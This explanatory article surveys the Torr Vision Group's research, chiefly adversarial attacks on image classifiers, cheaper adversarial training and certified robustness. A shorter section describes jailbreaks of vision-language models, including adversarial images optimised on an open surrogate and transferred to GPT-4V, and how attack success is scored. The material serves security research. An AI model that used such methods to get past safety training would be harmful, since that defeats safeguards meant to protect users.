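# From certified image robustness to multimodal jailbreaks in Oxford's Torr Vision Group

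## Who are the Torr Vision Group, and what problem did they start from?

The Torr Vision Group is a machine-learning research group in the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford. It began in 2005 as the Brookes Vision Group at Oxford Brookes University and moved to the University of Oxford in 2013, still led by Philip Torr. Its original subject was computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. It now describes its fields as AI safety and AI for science. The safety work covers language models, models that read both images and text, and software agents built on either. The science work aims to build systems that form and test hypotheses largely on their own, and has little to do with the attacks and defences that made the group known in machine-learning security.

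### People and partners

Torr took his doctorate at Oxford, spent six years at Microsoft Research and then became a professor at Oxford Brookes, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Philip Torr*. His reputation came from geometry and tracking, not security research. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Philip Torr FREng* credits him with pioneering work on three-dimensional reconstruction, dividing images into their parts and following moving objects.

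Adel Bibi brought much of the mathematics of robustness to the group. He took his master's degree and doctorate at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia and joined the Oxford group as a postdoctoral researcher in October 2020, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Adel Bibi*. He is now a senior researcher there. His closest collaborator before the move was Bernard Ghanem, a professor at KAUST. Ghanem co-wrote 13 of the 14 papers up to 2020 in ML Anthology's list *Bibi, Adel*, and the two still publish together.

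Puneet Dokania, a senior researcher in the group, also works for Five AI, a British self-driving startup that Bosch has since bought. At Bosch, Dokania leads work on large models for driving. Torr's professorial chair also carries Five AI's name, and Torr has been one of the company's founders or advisers. Jindong Gu, another senior researcher, divides his time between Oxford and Google, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Jindong Gu*. He wrote his doctorate in Munich under Volker Tresp, according to *Jindong Gu*, a speaker biography from the Peruvian university UCSP. Members of Tresp's laboratory also co-wrote work discussed below.

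The Torr Vision Group lists four senior researchers, nine research fellows and 21 graduate students. Several former doctoral students who co-wrote its robustness papers, including Francisco Eiras, Aleksandar Petrov, Cornelius Emde and Amartya Sanyal, have since left.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "stop sign", to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a stop sign may still look like a stop sign to a person, but the classifier labels it "speed limit". *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) traces the idea to work by Biggio and colleagues around 2011 on attacks that alter a model's inputs or corrupt its training data. Attacks on deep neural networks followed a few years later, first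 with images and then with text.

"Slightly" needs a number. Researchers call the largest change an attacker may make the perturbation budget, and write it as epsilon ($\epsilon$). In a colour image each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The most common budget caps the change to every one of those numbers separately:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the list of all the changes, and the infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest one. With $\epsilon = 8$, a pixel with the values (120, 64, 200) may become (128, 56, 203) but not (129, 64, 200), because the first value would change by 9. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) state their budget in whole pixel values in *MIP against Agent*, a study of doctored image patches on computer screens. Other norms measure the total change across the image, so an attacker can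 concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over all of them. A claim that a model resists attack means little without the norm and the value of $\epsilon$.

How does an attacker find a harmful change inside the budget? In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. From these it is possible to compute a gradient, which gives, for every pixel value at once, how much the model's error would grow if that value rose a little. The attack is then an optimisation problem. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and a measure of error $L$, the attacker looks for

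$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the budget after each one.

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private, so an outsider cannot run this procedure on it. The attacker can instead optimise the input on a surrogate, an open model whose weights are public, and send the result to the closed model. The attack transfers if it succeeds on a model it was not optimised against. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading version of GPT-4, this way, using adversarial images optimised on MiniGPT-4, a small open model. A white-box attack shows that a model has a weakness, while a transfer attack tests whether someone without the weights can exploit it.

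Both are ways of finding failures, and a failed attack proves nothing, since a better one may succeed. Trying every possible change is hopeless. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 values, and a budget of 8 allows each of them up to 17 settings. The number of permitted images can run to about 185,000 digits. This is the reason for certificates. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated set can change a stated property of the model's output. For a classifier the property is normally the label:

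$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ in the stated set.}$$

A certificate guarantees only that the label for one input will stay the same under a given set of changes. The label may still be wrong, and the guarantee does not cover changes outside the set. For example, a certificate against small pixel changes need not hold if someone rotates the picture.

Most of Bibi's early work at Oxford was on attacking image classifiers, defending them and proving their robustness. Of the six papers that ML Anthology lists for 2022, five are about defending or certifying models against perturbed inputs and none is about language models. The first listed papers on language models are from 2023, starting with a study of how unequally these models treat different languages when they split text into tokens. Both papers listed for 2026 are about language models. Bibi presented the two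 subjects as continuous in the abstract of an April 2024 lecture in Abu Dhabi. The abstract, in MBZUAI's *AI Safety Research* (2024), starts with provable guarantees against worst-case adversaries and builds to the alignment of language models.

### Models that answer in text

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. In the usual open design, an image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the user's question as one sequence and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

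This design matters to an attacker because gradients can flow from the words of the answer back to the pixels of the image. The mathematics is almost the same as for attacking a classifier. An attack on a classifier increases the error on the correct label, while Aichberger and colleagues reduce the error on a text they choose until the model produces it. The range of possible harm is larger, because a VLM can in principle produce any text, not just a wrong label from a fixed list.

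Developers try to limit that range through training. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) divide language model training into three stages. Pre-training on a large amount of text gives the model its abilities. Instruction fine-tuning teaches it to do what a user asks, whatever that is. Finally, safety training, or safety fine-tuning, teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In the simplest version, developers train the model to reproduce refusals paired with harmful requests. Other versions give it two answers to the same request and train it to favour the better one, or lower the probability of the worse one.

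A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. It may be ordinary writing, such as a role-play scenario wrapped around the request, or a string of characters or pattern of image noise that an optimiser has found. The optimised kind is an adversarial example in the original sense, found by using a gradient, with a limit, epsilon, on how much the input may change. Written jailbreaks have no such limit, and there is no agreed measure of how far a role-play scenario is from a plain question. This is one way in which the concepts of image robustness fit language badly.

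Scoring also differs. A researcher tests a classifier by comparing its label with the correct one. A language model's answer to a harmful request has no correct label, so someone or something has to judge it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts judged to have produced the attacker's intended output. Chen and colleagues put 1,445 harmful questions to a model under attack and counted the harmful answers, so a single one would give an ASR of 0.07%.

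They counted successes in two ways. One method searches the answer for a fixed list of refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. This takes little computation, but it also counts harmless nonsense as a success. The other method uses a second language model, in their case Meta's LLaMA-Guard, to classify the answer as harmful or not. The figures in the main part of their paper come from the second method. Other researchers use commercial toxicity detectors or human readers.

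An ASR also depends on the requests used. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a judge model from the HarmBench test suite to measure Meta's LLaMA-2 7B as released. Its ASR was 0% on one standard set of harmful requests and 19% on another. An attack that reaches 20% may therefore have raised the ASR by 20 percentage points or by only one, and percentages from papers with different requests and judges are not directly comparable.

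### Funding

The group's grants show the same change of subject. In 2021 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body, made Torr one of its first five Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows. Torr said in the University of Oxford's *Professor Philip Torr named by UKRI as one of five Turing AI fellows* that he aimed to make deep neural networks "more robust and less vulnerable to adversarial interference", and gave autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis as examples. The five fellows shared £18 million. UKRI's *Turing Artificial Intelligence World-Leading Researcher Fellowships* describes awards of roughly £3 million to £5 million each, lasting up to five years and starting by October 2021.

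The later awards are about agents, programs in which a language model or VLM acts on a computer instead of only writing text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced seed grants of up to £200,000 for 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications. One went to Bibi, Torr and Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute for work on the safety of these agents. The project's title ends with "Certification", which was also the goal of the image work. Bibi told the Oxford Robotics Institute in *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* that such systems already send emails and make bank transactions.

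The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers secure major international funding for AI safety and cybersecurity* describes two more awards. A 36-month grant from KAUST funds joint work with Ghanem on keeping AI agents safe and reliable. Oxford is also receiving €582,000 over three years from the European Union's Horizon Europe programme as one of 18 partners in GENESIS-AI, whose industrial members include Siemens, Airbus and Bosch. GENESIS-AI is a less direct continuation, because it aims to use generative AI to defend digital infrastructure, and the safety of the AI itself is only part of that. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving is also supporting a project on the transfer of attacks between VLMs until June 2027, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*.

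### Who led the papers

Torr co-authored all the language-model papers above from the group's members, but the people who did most of the work often worked elsewhere. In machine learning, the first author normally does the largest share of the work and the last authors supervise.

By that convention, the study of safety training by Jain and colleagues is largely a Five AI paper. Four of its seven authors list the company, Samyak Jain did the work as an intern there, and Torr is the only author whose sole affiliation is Oxford. Dokania, the last author, lists both. The GPT-4V tests came from Munich and Oxford. Shuo Chen was at the University of Munich and Siemens, Tresp was a co-author, and Gu was the corresponding author. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) ask whether further training a finished model has to weaken its refusals. The paper's first two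 authors list Microsoft Research and KAIST, a South Korean university, and others come from KAUST and Montréal. The work took place during an internship at Oxford, and Bibi was one of two joint advisers.

Other papers have closer ties to Oxford. Eiras led *Do as I Do (Safely)* while at Oxford, with Bibi as last author. Lukas Aichberger, first author of the study of image patches, was affiliated with both Johannes Kepler University Linz and Oxford, and his five co-authors were all at Oxford. The earlier work on certificates relied on researchers at KAUST. *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing* and *DeformRS*, both from 2022, have Motasem Alfarra as first author and Ghanem as last, with Bibi and Torr in between.

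A finding of "the group" is therefore one that its members co-wrote, whoever led the work. Because of this overlap, if a Five AI paper and a KAUST paper share an Oxford co-author, their agreement is weaker confirmation than the same result from a laboratory with no connection to either.

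## Can training make an image classifier resist adversarial examples?

Training can make a classifier resist adversarial examples, but only partly, and at a cost in ordinary accuracy. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The most robust network of its size labelled 81% of clean test pictures correctly, but only 51% of pictures attacked with a budget of $\epsilon = 8$. Training for a budget of 2 left clean accuracy at 91%, and training for a budget of 16 reduced it to 62%. (These papers divide pixel values by 255, so their 8/255 is a budget of 8 here.)

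These figures come from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. The Oxford group worked on reducing the computation it requires and on finding out when apparent robustness is real.

### From one gradient step to a training method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest gradient attack. It takes one step:

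$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

FGSM raises or lowers each pixel value by the full budget, depending only on the sign of the gradient. If the error were a linear function of the pixel values, no attack within the budget could do better. A real network's error is nonlinear, so the best direction at the original picture may be a poor one once the pixel values have changed by a few levels.

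PGD copes with the curvature by taking smaller steps, of size $\alpha$, and computing a new gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

The clip function keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original. Many versions of the attack start at a random point inside this budget, and a careful tester repeats it from several such points. De Jorge and colleagues test their networks with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

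Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For a network with weights $\theta$ and $N$ labelled pictures, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is the worst permitted change to each picture, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed pictures. Finding the exact inner maximum is NP-hard, so in practice an attack such as FGSM or PGD approximates it. The network then learns to resist the changes that the attack finds, but there is no guarantee that it will resist those the attack misses.

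Training against a stronger attack takes more computation. Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does each weight update. Training against single-step FGSM therefore takes two forward-backward passes per batch of images, and training against ten-step PGD takes eleven.

### Attacks on models that label every pixel

The group's early attack studies were about semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Arnab, Miksik and Torr, all then at Oxford, attacked eight network designs on two datasets, Pascal VOC (internet photographs) and Cityscapes (street scenes taken from cars). They measured intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the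 total area the two cover, and reported how much of its IoU on clean images each network kept under attack.

No network was very robust. Even at $\epsilon = 0.25$, a change that rounding to whole pixel values would usually erase, every network lost at least 9% of its IoU. Some lost much less than others, but neither accuracy nor size predicted which ones would. PSPNet was the most accurate on clean pictures, yet Deeplab v2 did better under attack at every $\epsilon$ tested. E-Net, with 1.5 megabytes of weights, was about as vulnerable as Dilated-Net, with 513 megabytes. Networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, were generally more robust than those without.

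Part of Deeplab v2's advantage came from the attack being computed at only one of the three sizes the network uses. The network processes each picture at 50%, 75% and 100% of full size and takes the most confident answer for each pixel. An iterative attack computed at full size cut the full-size branch's IoU to 15.5% of its clean level, but the half-size branch kept 96.9%. When Arnab and colleagues computed the attack on all three sizes together, every branch fell to between 16% and 21% of its clean level, and the combined network fell to 21.5%.

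Altering the picture before classification also seemed more effective than it was. At $\epsilon = 8$, Deeplab v2 had an IoU of 15.5% with no defence. Random JPEG recompression raised that to 47.7%, and random blurring to 43.5%. The researchers then used an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. They averaged the gradient over ten random versions of the alteration, and where a step had no usable gradient, as with JPEG, they computed the gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged. The IoU fell to 19.7% with recompression and 18.4% with blurring.

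A third case involved conditional random fields, a processing stage that encourages neighbouring pixels to take the same label. Networks with this stage resisted ordinary FGSM and PGD better because it made them more confident. Average confidence rose from 95.2% to 99.1%, which shrinks the error and leaves the attack with a weak gradient to follow, an effect called gradient masking. Smoothing the labels more strongly did not help, even though adversarial changes look like fine-grained noise. An FGSM attack computed on the same network without the stage was more effective, and an attack that aimed for the least likely class removed the advantage altogether.

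Segmentation also needs more attack steps than classification, because the attacker has to change thousands of labels at once. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, a study led from Munich with Torr as last author, traced part of the difficulty to the error that PGD maximises. It is an average over all pixels, and the pixels that are already wrong have the largest errors. They dominate the gradient, although making them more wrong gains the attacker nothing. SegPGD therefore weights the two groups differently:

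$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j \in \text{correct}} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k \in \text{wrong}} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here $HW$ is the number of pixels, $t$ the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. At the first step the loss counts only correctly labelled pixels, and by the last step it counts correctly and incorrectly labelled pixels almost equally. Keeping $\lambda$ at zero throughout works less well, because pixels whose labels the attack has already changed return to their correct labels.

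Gu and colleagues also showed that testing with a weak attack can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. They trained PSPNet on Cityscapes against three-step PGD at a budget of 8. Its mean IoU, averaged over classes, was 71.3% on clean images, 28.8% under a ten-step attack and 4.0% under a hundred-step attack. Training with SegPGD instead raised the hundred-step result to 13.0%.

With seven attack steps in training instead of three, SegPGD's lead over ordinary PGD was only 0.3 points on the same test (23.1% against 22.8%). DDCAT, an earlier defence from other researchers, was within a tenth of a point of three-step SegPGD training under the hundred-step attack, but four points behind on Pascal VOC. The number of attack steps in training mattered more here than how the attack weighted the pixels.

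### Why one-step training collapses

Training against FGSM takes less computation, but it can fail as the attack budget grows. De Jorge and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 this way for a budget of 6, and it classified 56% of PGD-attacked pictures correctly. At a budget of 8, the figure fell to 0%, while accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, from 85.6% to 86.4%.

Eric Wong and colleagues had described this failure in 2020 and called it catastrophic overfitting. Robustness grows during the first part of training, then vanishes within a few updates. The network still resists FGSM, so a developer who tests only with the training attack won't notice the failure. The error surface around each picture has become sharply curved, but FGSM relies on a nearly straight surface. Its single step therefore produces harmless changes, and training on them doesn't make the network robust.

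Two remedies already existed. Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point inside the budget, which worked on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 but failed at 10. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, that keeps the error surface nearly linear. It prevented the collapse but tripled the computation needed for training.

De Jorge, who worked at both Oxford and the company NAVER LABS Europe, found a cheaper remedy with colleagues by asking what the random start was for. Earlier methods had treated the noise as part of the attack and clipped the sum of noise and gradient step back to the budget. With strong noise, clipping cuts away much of the gradient step, and what remains is closer to random noise than to an attack. Their method, Noise-FGSM (N-FGSM), treats the noise as a change to the training picture that comes before the attack, like cropping or flipping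 it. One update goes as follows:

1. Add random noise to the picture, drawing each value uniformly between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the error at this noisy picture.
3. Move every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and do not clip the result back to the budget.
4. Update the weights using the result and the original label.

For a budget of 8, a pixel value may therefore move by up to 24 during training, although the test still allows only 8. Without noise, FGSM collapsed at every larger gradient step size tested. Noise alone gave little protection except against small budgets.

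The result also counts against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier suggestion that a random start helps mainly by making the training perturbations smaller on average, so that the error surface stays nearly linear across them. For a picture with $d$ values, the expected squared length of an N-FGSM perturbation is $\tfrac{7}{3}d\epsilon^2$, compared with $d\epsilon^2$ for FGSM and about $0.79\,d\epsilon^2$ for FGSM with Wong's random start. N-FGSM has the largest perturbations of the three on average, yet it is the only one that avoids the collapse at large budgets.

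The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the same small network, first on clean images and then under the 50-step PGD test. Passes are counted using the rule above.

| Training method | Passes per update | Budget 8: clean / attacked | Budget 16: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 86.4% / 0.0% | 77.1% / 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 2 | 84.1% / 46.1% | 76.7% / 0.0% |
| GradAlign | about 6 | 81.9% / 48.1% | 61.3% / 26.6% |
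| N-FGSM | 2 | 80.6% / 48.1% | 63.2% / 27.7% |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 80.7% / 51.3% | 62.1% / 32.2% |

N-FGSM thus matches GradAlign with a third of the compute, but it falls short of ten-step PGD, and the gap grows with the perturbation budget. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM reached 26.1% at a budget of 12, while PGD training reached 37.7%. N-FGSM also needs some tuning. The default noise was enough for the small network in all but one setting, but a larger network needed adjustments in three.

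The attacked accuracies are also upper limits, because a better attack may lower them. De Jorge and colleagues repeated some tests with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. N-FGSM's accuracy fell from 48.1% under PGD to 44.4% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8, and from 27.7% to 19.0% at 16. GradAlign's accuracy fell by similar amounts, so the comparison between the two methods is still valid.

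### Causing the collapse on purpose

N-FGSM avoids catastrophic overfitting but does not reveal its cause. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. Ortiz-Jimenez, from the Swiss university EPFL, did the work while visiting Oxford and shared first authorship with de Jorge.

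Their method was to plant an easy clue in every picture. Each class $y$ received its own pattern $v(y)$ of broad light and dark areas, with every value either $+1$ or $-1$, and each picture became

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

The strength $\beta$ is measured on the same scale as the attack budget. At $\beta = 8$ the pattern shifts every pixel value by 8, so an attacker with a budget of 6 can cancel most but not all of the clue.

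The researchers then ran FGSM training at budgets of 4 and 6, at which training on the original CIFAR-10 images does not collapse. When the pattern was much weaker than the budget, the network learned as if the pattern were absent. When it was much stronger, the network classified by the pattern alone and was robust, since no permitted change could hide it. When the two were about equal, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero. The same manipulation also caused collapses on other datasets, with a larger network and with a different norm.

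To find out which information the networks were using, the researchers tested them on three sets of pictures: one with the right patterns, one with none, and one with the patterns swapped between classes. A network trained with PGD used both the pattern and the picture. A network trained without attacks used only the pattern and got almost everything wrong when the patterns were swapped. A network trained with FGSM at first behaved like the PGD network, but switched to using only the pattern around the eighth pass through the data.

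They explain this switch by the curvature of the error surface. Neither the pattern nor the picture is enough for robust classification, so the network has to combine them, which makes the surface more curved. PGD can still find harmful changes on such a surface, and training against it limits the curvature. FGSM can't find them, and once its attacks stop working, nothing in training penalises reliance on the easy clue, so the network drops the harder information. The final curvature under FGSM was about 100 times that under PGD.

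A control experiment supports this account. The researchers removed everything in the images that overlapped with the planted patterns, so the network didn't need to combine the two. The curvature stayed low, and none of the settings they had used before led to a collapse.

Natural pictures may fail for the same reason, but this is less certain. On unmodified CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, curvature also rises sharply when robust accuracy collapses, which fits the explanation but does not identify the features responsible. Fine detail seems to be involved. After the researchers filtered it out, FGSM training at that budget reached 47.0% robust accuracy instead of 0%, close to the 49.7% of PGD training on the same filtered pictures. At a budget of 16, robust accuracy stayed at zero even with the filter, so fine detail cannot be the whole cause.

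One of their side results shows that testing a defence with PGD alone can overstate its robustness. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, some collapsed networks seemed to withstand both the one-step FGSM attack and the multi-step PGD attack, but tests with AutoAttack showed that they were not robust. The curvature that had disabled FGSM was also hindering PGD.

### A defence without training, and an independent test

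Adversarial training is expensive even in its cheap forms, which makes a defence that needs no training attractive. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed one. The work was led from KAUST, with Bibi and Torr among the authors. Their anti-adversary layer sits in front of a finished classifier $f$ and runs an attack backwards. It takes the label $\hat{y}(x)$ that the classifier already predicts and changes the picture to make the classifier more confident in it:

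$$g(x) = f(x + \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \arg\min_{\zeta} L\big(f(x+\zeta),\, \hat{y}(x)\big)$$

In practice, the layer starts with the unmodified image and takes two gradient-sign steps. Each step follows the FGSM rule with the sign reversed and uses the predicted label, because the true label is unknown when the classifier is in use.

Alfarra and colleagues reported that putting the layer in front of five adversarially trained models raised average accuracy under AutoAttack by 19% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on CIFAR-100, with virtually no loss on clean pictures. They also proved that SimBA, a simple attack that needs only the model's outputs, requires more queries once the layer is in place. The proof assumes that the layer moves the picture along the same direction that SimBA is trying at that moment.

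The layer preserves clean accuracy because it only strengthens the answer that the classifier already gives, so it must strengthen wrong answers too. If an attacker finds a changed picture that fools the original classifier, the layer pushes that picture further into the wrong class. The layer can make such pictures harder to find, but it cannot correct them.

An independent study supports this. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), from the University of Tübingen, DeepMind and Everyday Robots, re-examined nine defences that run some optimisation while classifying. One was the anti-adversary layer, whose original paper had reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. Croce and colleagues measured 66.6%, the same as the underlying model without the layer, and found that adding the layer made classification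 take eight times as long.

The layer did not reduce robustness, but any robustness it added did not survive a suitable attack. This agrees with the original paper's statement that robustness under an attack tailored to the layer is at least that of the underlying model. It contradicts the claim of a significant improvement, at least in the worst case.

Alfarra and colleagues had argued that the worst case may matter little in practice, because commercial services tend to hide the inner workings of their models. The retest weakens that argument too, because its attack, RayS, uses only the label that the model returns. The layer is built to leave labels unchanged, so it should have little effect on such an attack. It may still slow attacks that depend on the model's confidence scores, as the theorem about SimBA suggests.

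The other eight defences also scored lower than their papers had reported. Four of them made an already robust model weaker. The largest drop, from 65.1% to 12.6%, was for another method that alters the picture before classifying it.

Croce and colleagues had to choose a different attack for each design, because a defence can defeat a standard attack without being robust. If a defence is random, the attacker averages gradients over many runs. If part of the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker replaces that part with a simple function, often one that returns its input unchanged. Arnab and colleagues had used both techniques against JPEG recompression five years earlier. The attacker can also optimise the attack on the underlying model without the defence and transfer the result, or use an attack that needs no gradients, as with the anti-adversary layer.

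Even a transfer test can mislead. One of the nine defences, which adds a layer based on differential equations, had been tested by running AutoAttack on the underlying model and feeding the output to the defended one. But AutoAttack returns the original picture whenever it fails, and the underlying model was already robust, so most of the pictures in the test were unaltered. In a retest on 1,000 pictures, the defended model's accuracy was 60.9% under the old procedure and 52.2% under a transfer attack that changed every picture, slightly below the 53.9% of the model without the extra layer.

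RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image robustness, dealt with the problem by restricting entry. As of 2022, it excluded models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or optimise while classifying, which rules out the anti-adversary layer. The restriction makes scores comparable because a standard attack can test every entry fairly, but new kinds of defence have to be tested case by case. The rules and accuracies given here date from that period, and newer models may score higher.

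## What can be proved about an image classifier under attack?

Researchers can certify that a classifier's label for a given picture will stay the same under every change to the picture below a certain size. But the certificate applies to a modified version of the classifier, covers only small changes, and has a small chance of being wrong.

Randomized smoothing made such proofs practical for large networks. It classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the majority answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, proved the theorem that the Oxford group later extended. Two earlier papers had proved guarantees for the same method, but with smaller radii than the method can guarantee.

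The theorem measures a change by its Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, with pixel values divided by 255. A change of norm 1 could alter a single value by the full 255, a hundred values by about 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each.

### The vote and its guarantee

Take any classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often when random noise $\eta$ is added to the picture:

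$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Every pixel value receives its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same label to every picture $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

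The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A$ is at least 0.9 and $p_B$ is at most 0.1. Then $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or about 0.64.

The proof works because the noisy copies of $x$ and those of $x+\delta$ overlap heavily. If $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies of $x$ "stop sign", it can't label most of the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ something else unless $\delta$ is large enough. How large depends on $f$, so the proof uses the worst possible $f$. Of all classifiers that give label $A$ to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$, this is the one that gives it to the smallest share of the noisy copies of $x+\delta$.

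An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart, gives the answer. The worst classifier cuts the space of pictures in two with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. With only two classes, it gives label $A$ to the second cloud with probability

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example, a change of norm 0.3 could lower the vote for the label from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 could bring it down to 50%.

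The theorem assumes nothing about how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size. It is also tight, because for any change larger than $R$, some classifier with the same two probabilities would change its label. Proving a larger radius therefore requires more information about $f$ than the votes provide.

### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

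1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a value that $p_A$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence, and set $p_B$ to one minus that value.
4. If the value is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each picture. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about $4.3\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and the usual 100,000 samples, no picture can have a certified radius above about 0.95, however far it is from any other class.

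More noise raises the limit but destroys detail in the picture. Researchers train $f$ on noisy pictures, which only partly compensates. The usual measure is certified accuracy at a radius, the share of test pictures that the method labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.25$, and 12% at radius 3 with $\sigma = 1$. Accuracy on clean pictures was 67% with the weaker noise and 44% with the stronger.

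The loss of accuracy is uneven across classes. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, cite measurements by Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues at two noise levels. Accuracy on cats, the worst class, fell from 67% at $\sigma = 0.12$ to 22% at $\sigma = 1$, where accuracy on ships was still 68%. Smoothing shrinks regions of image space surrounded by other classes, and cats seem to occupy more of these regions.

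### A noise level for each picture

A picture far from any other class can take strong noise and earn a large radius. One near a boundary needs weak noise, or the vote will go to the wrong class. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, therefore choose $\sigma$ separately for each picture, as the value that makes the certified radius largest:

$$\sigma_x^* = \arg\max_{\sigma} \; \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(p_A(x;\sigma)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(p_B(x;\sigma)\big)\Big)$$

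They solve this by gradient ascent. At each step they draw standard noise, multiply it by the current $\sigma$, classify the result and adjust $\sigma$ in the direction that increases the estimated radius. Writing the noise this way makes the gradient much less erratic. The search lowered $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one picture and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another. The certification procedure then runs as before with the new $\sigma$.

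On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 40.1% to 47.8% without retraining, and to 50.4% when training also used a separate noise level for each image. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 49.0%, 53.6% and 58.4%. Certified accuracy also rose for networks trained for smoothing in two other ways. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because Alfarra and colleagues picked the best number of search steps for each radius, a setting that the fixed-noise baseline doesn't have.

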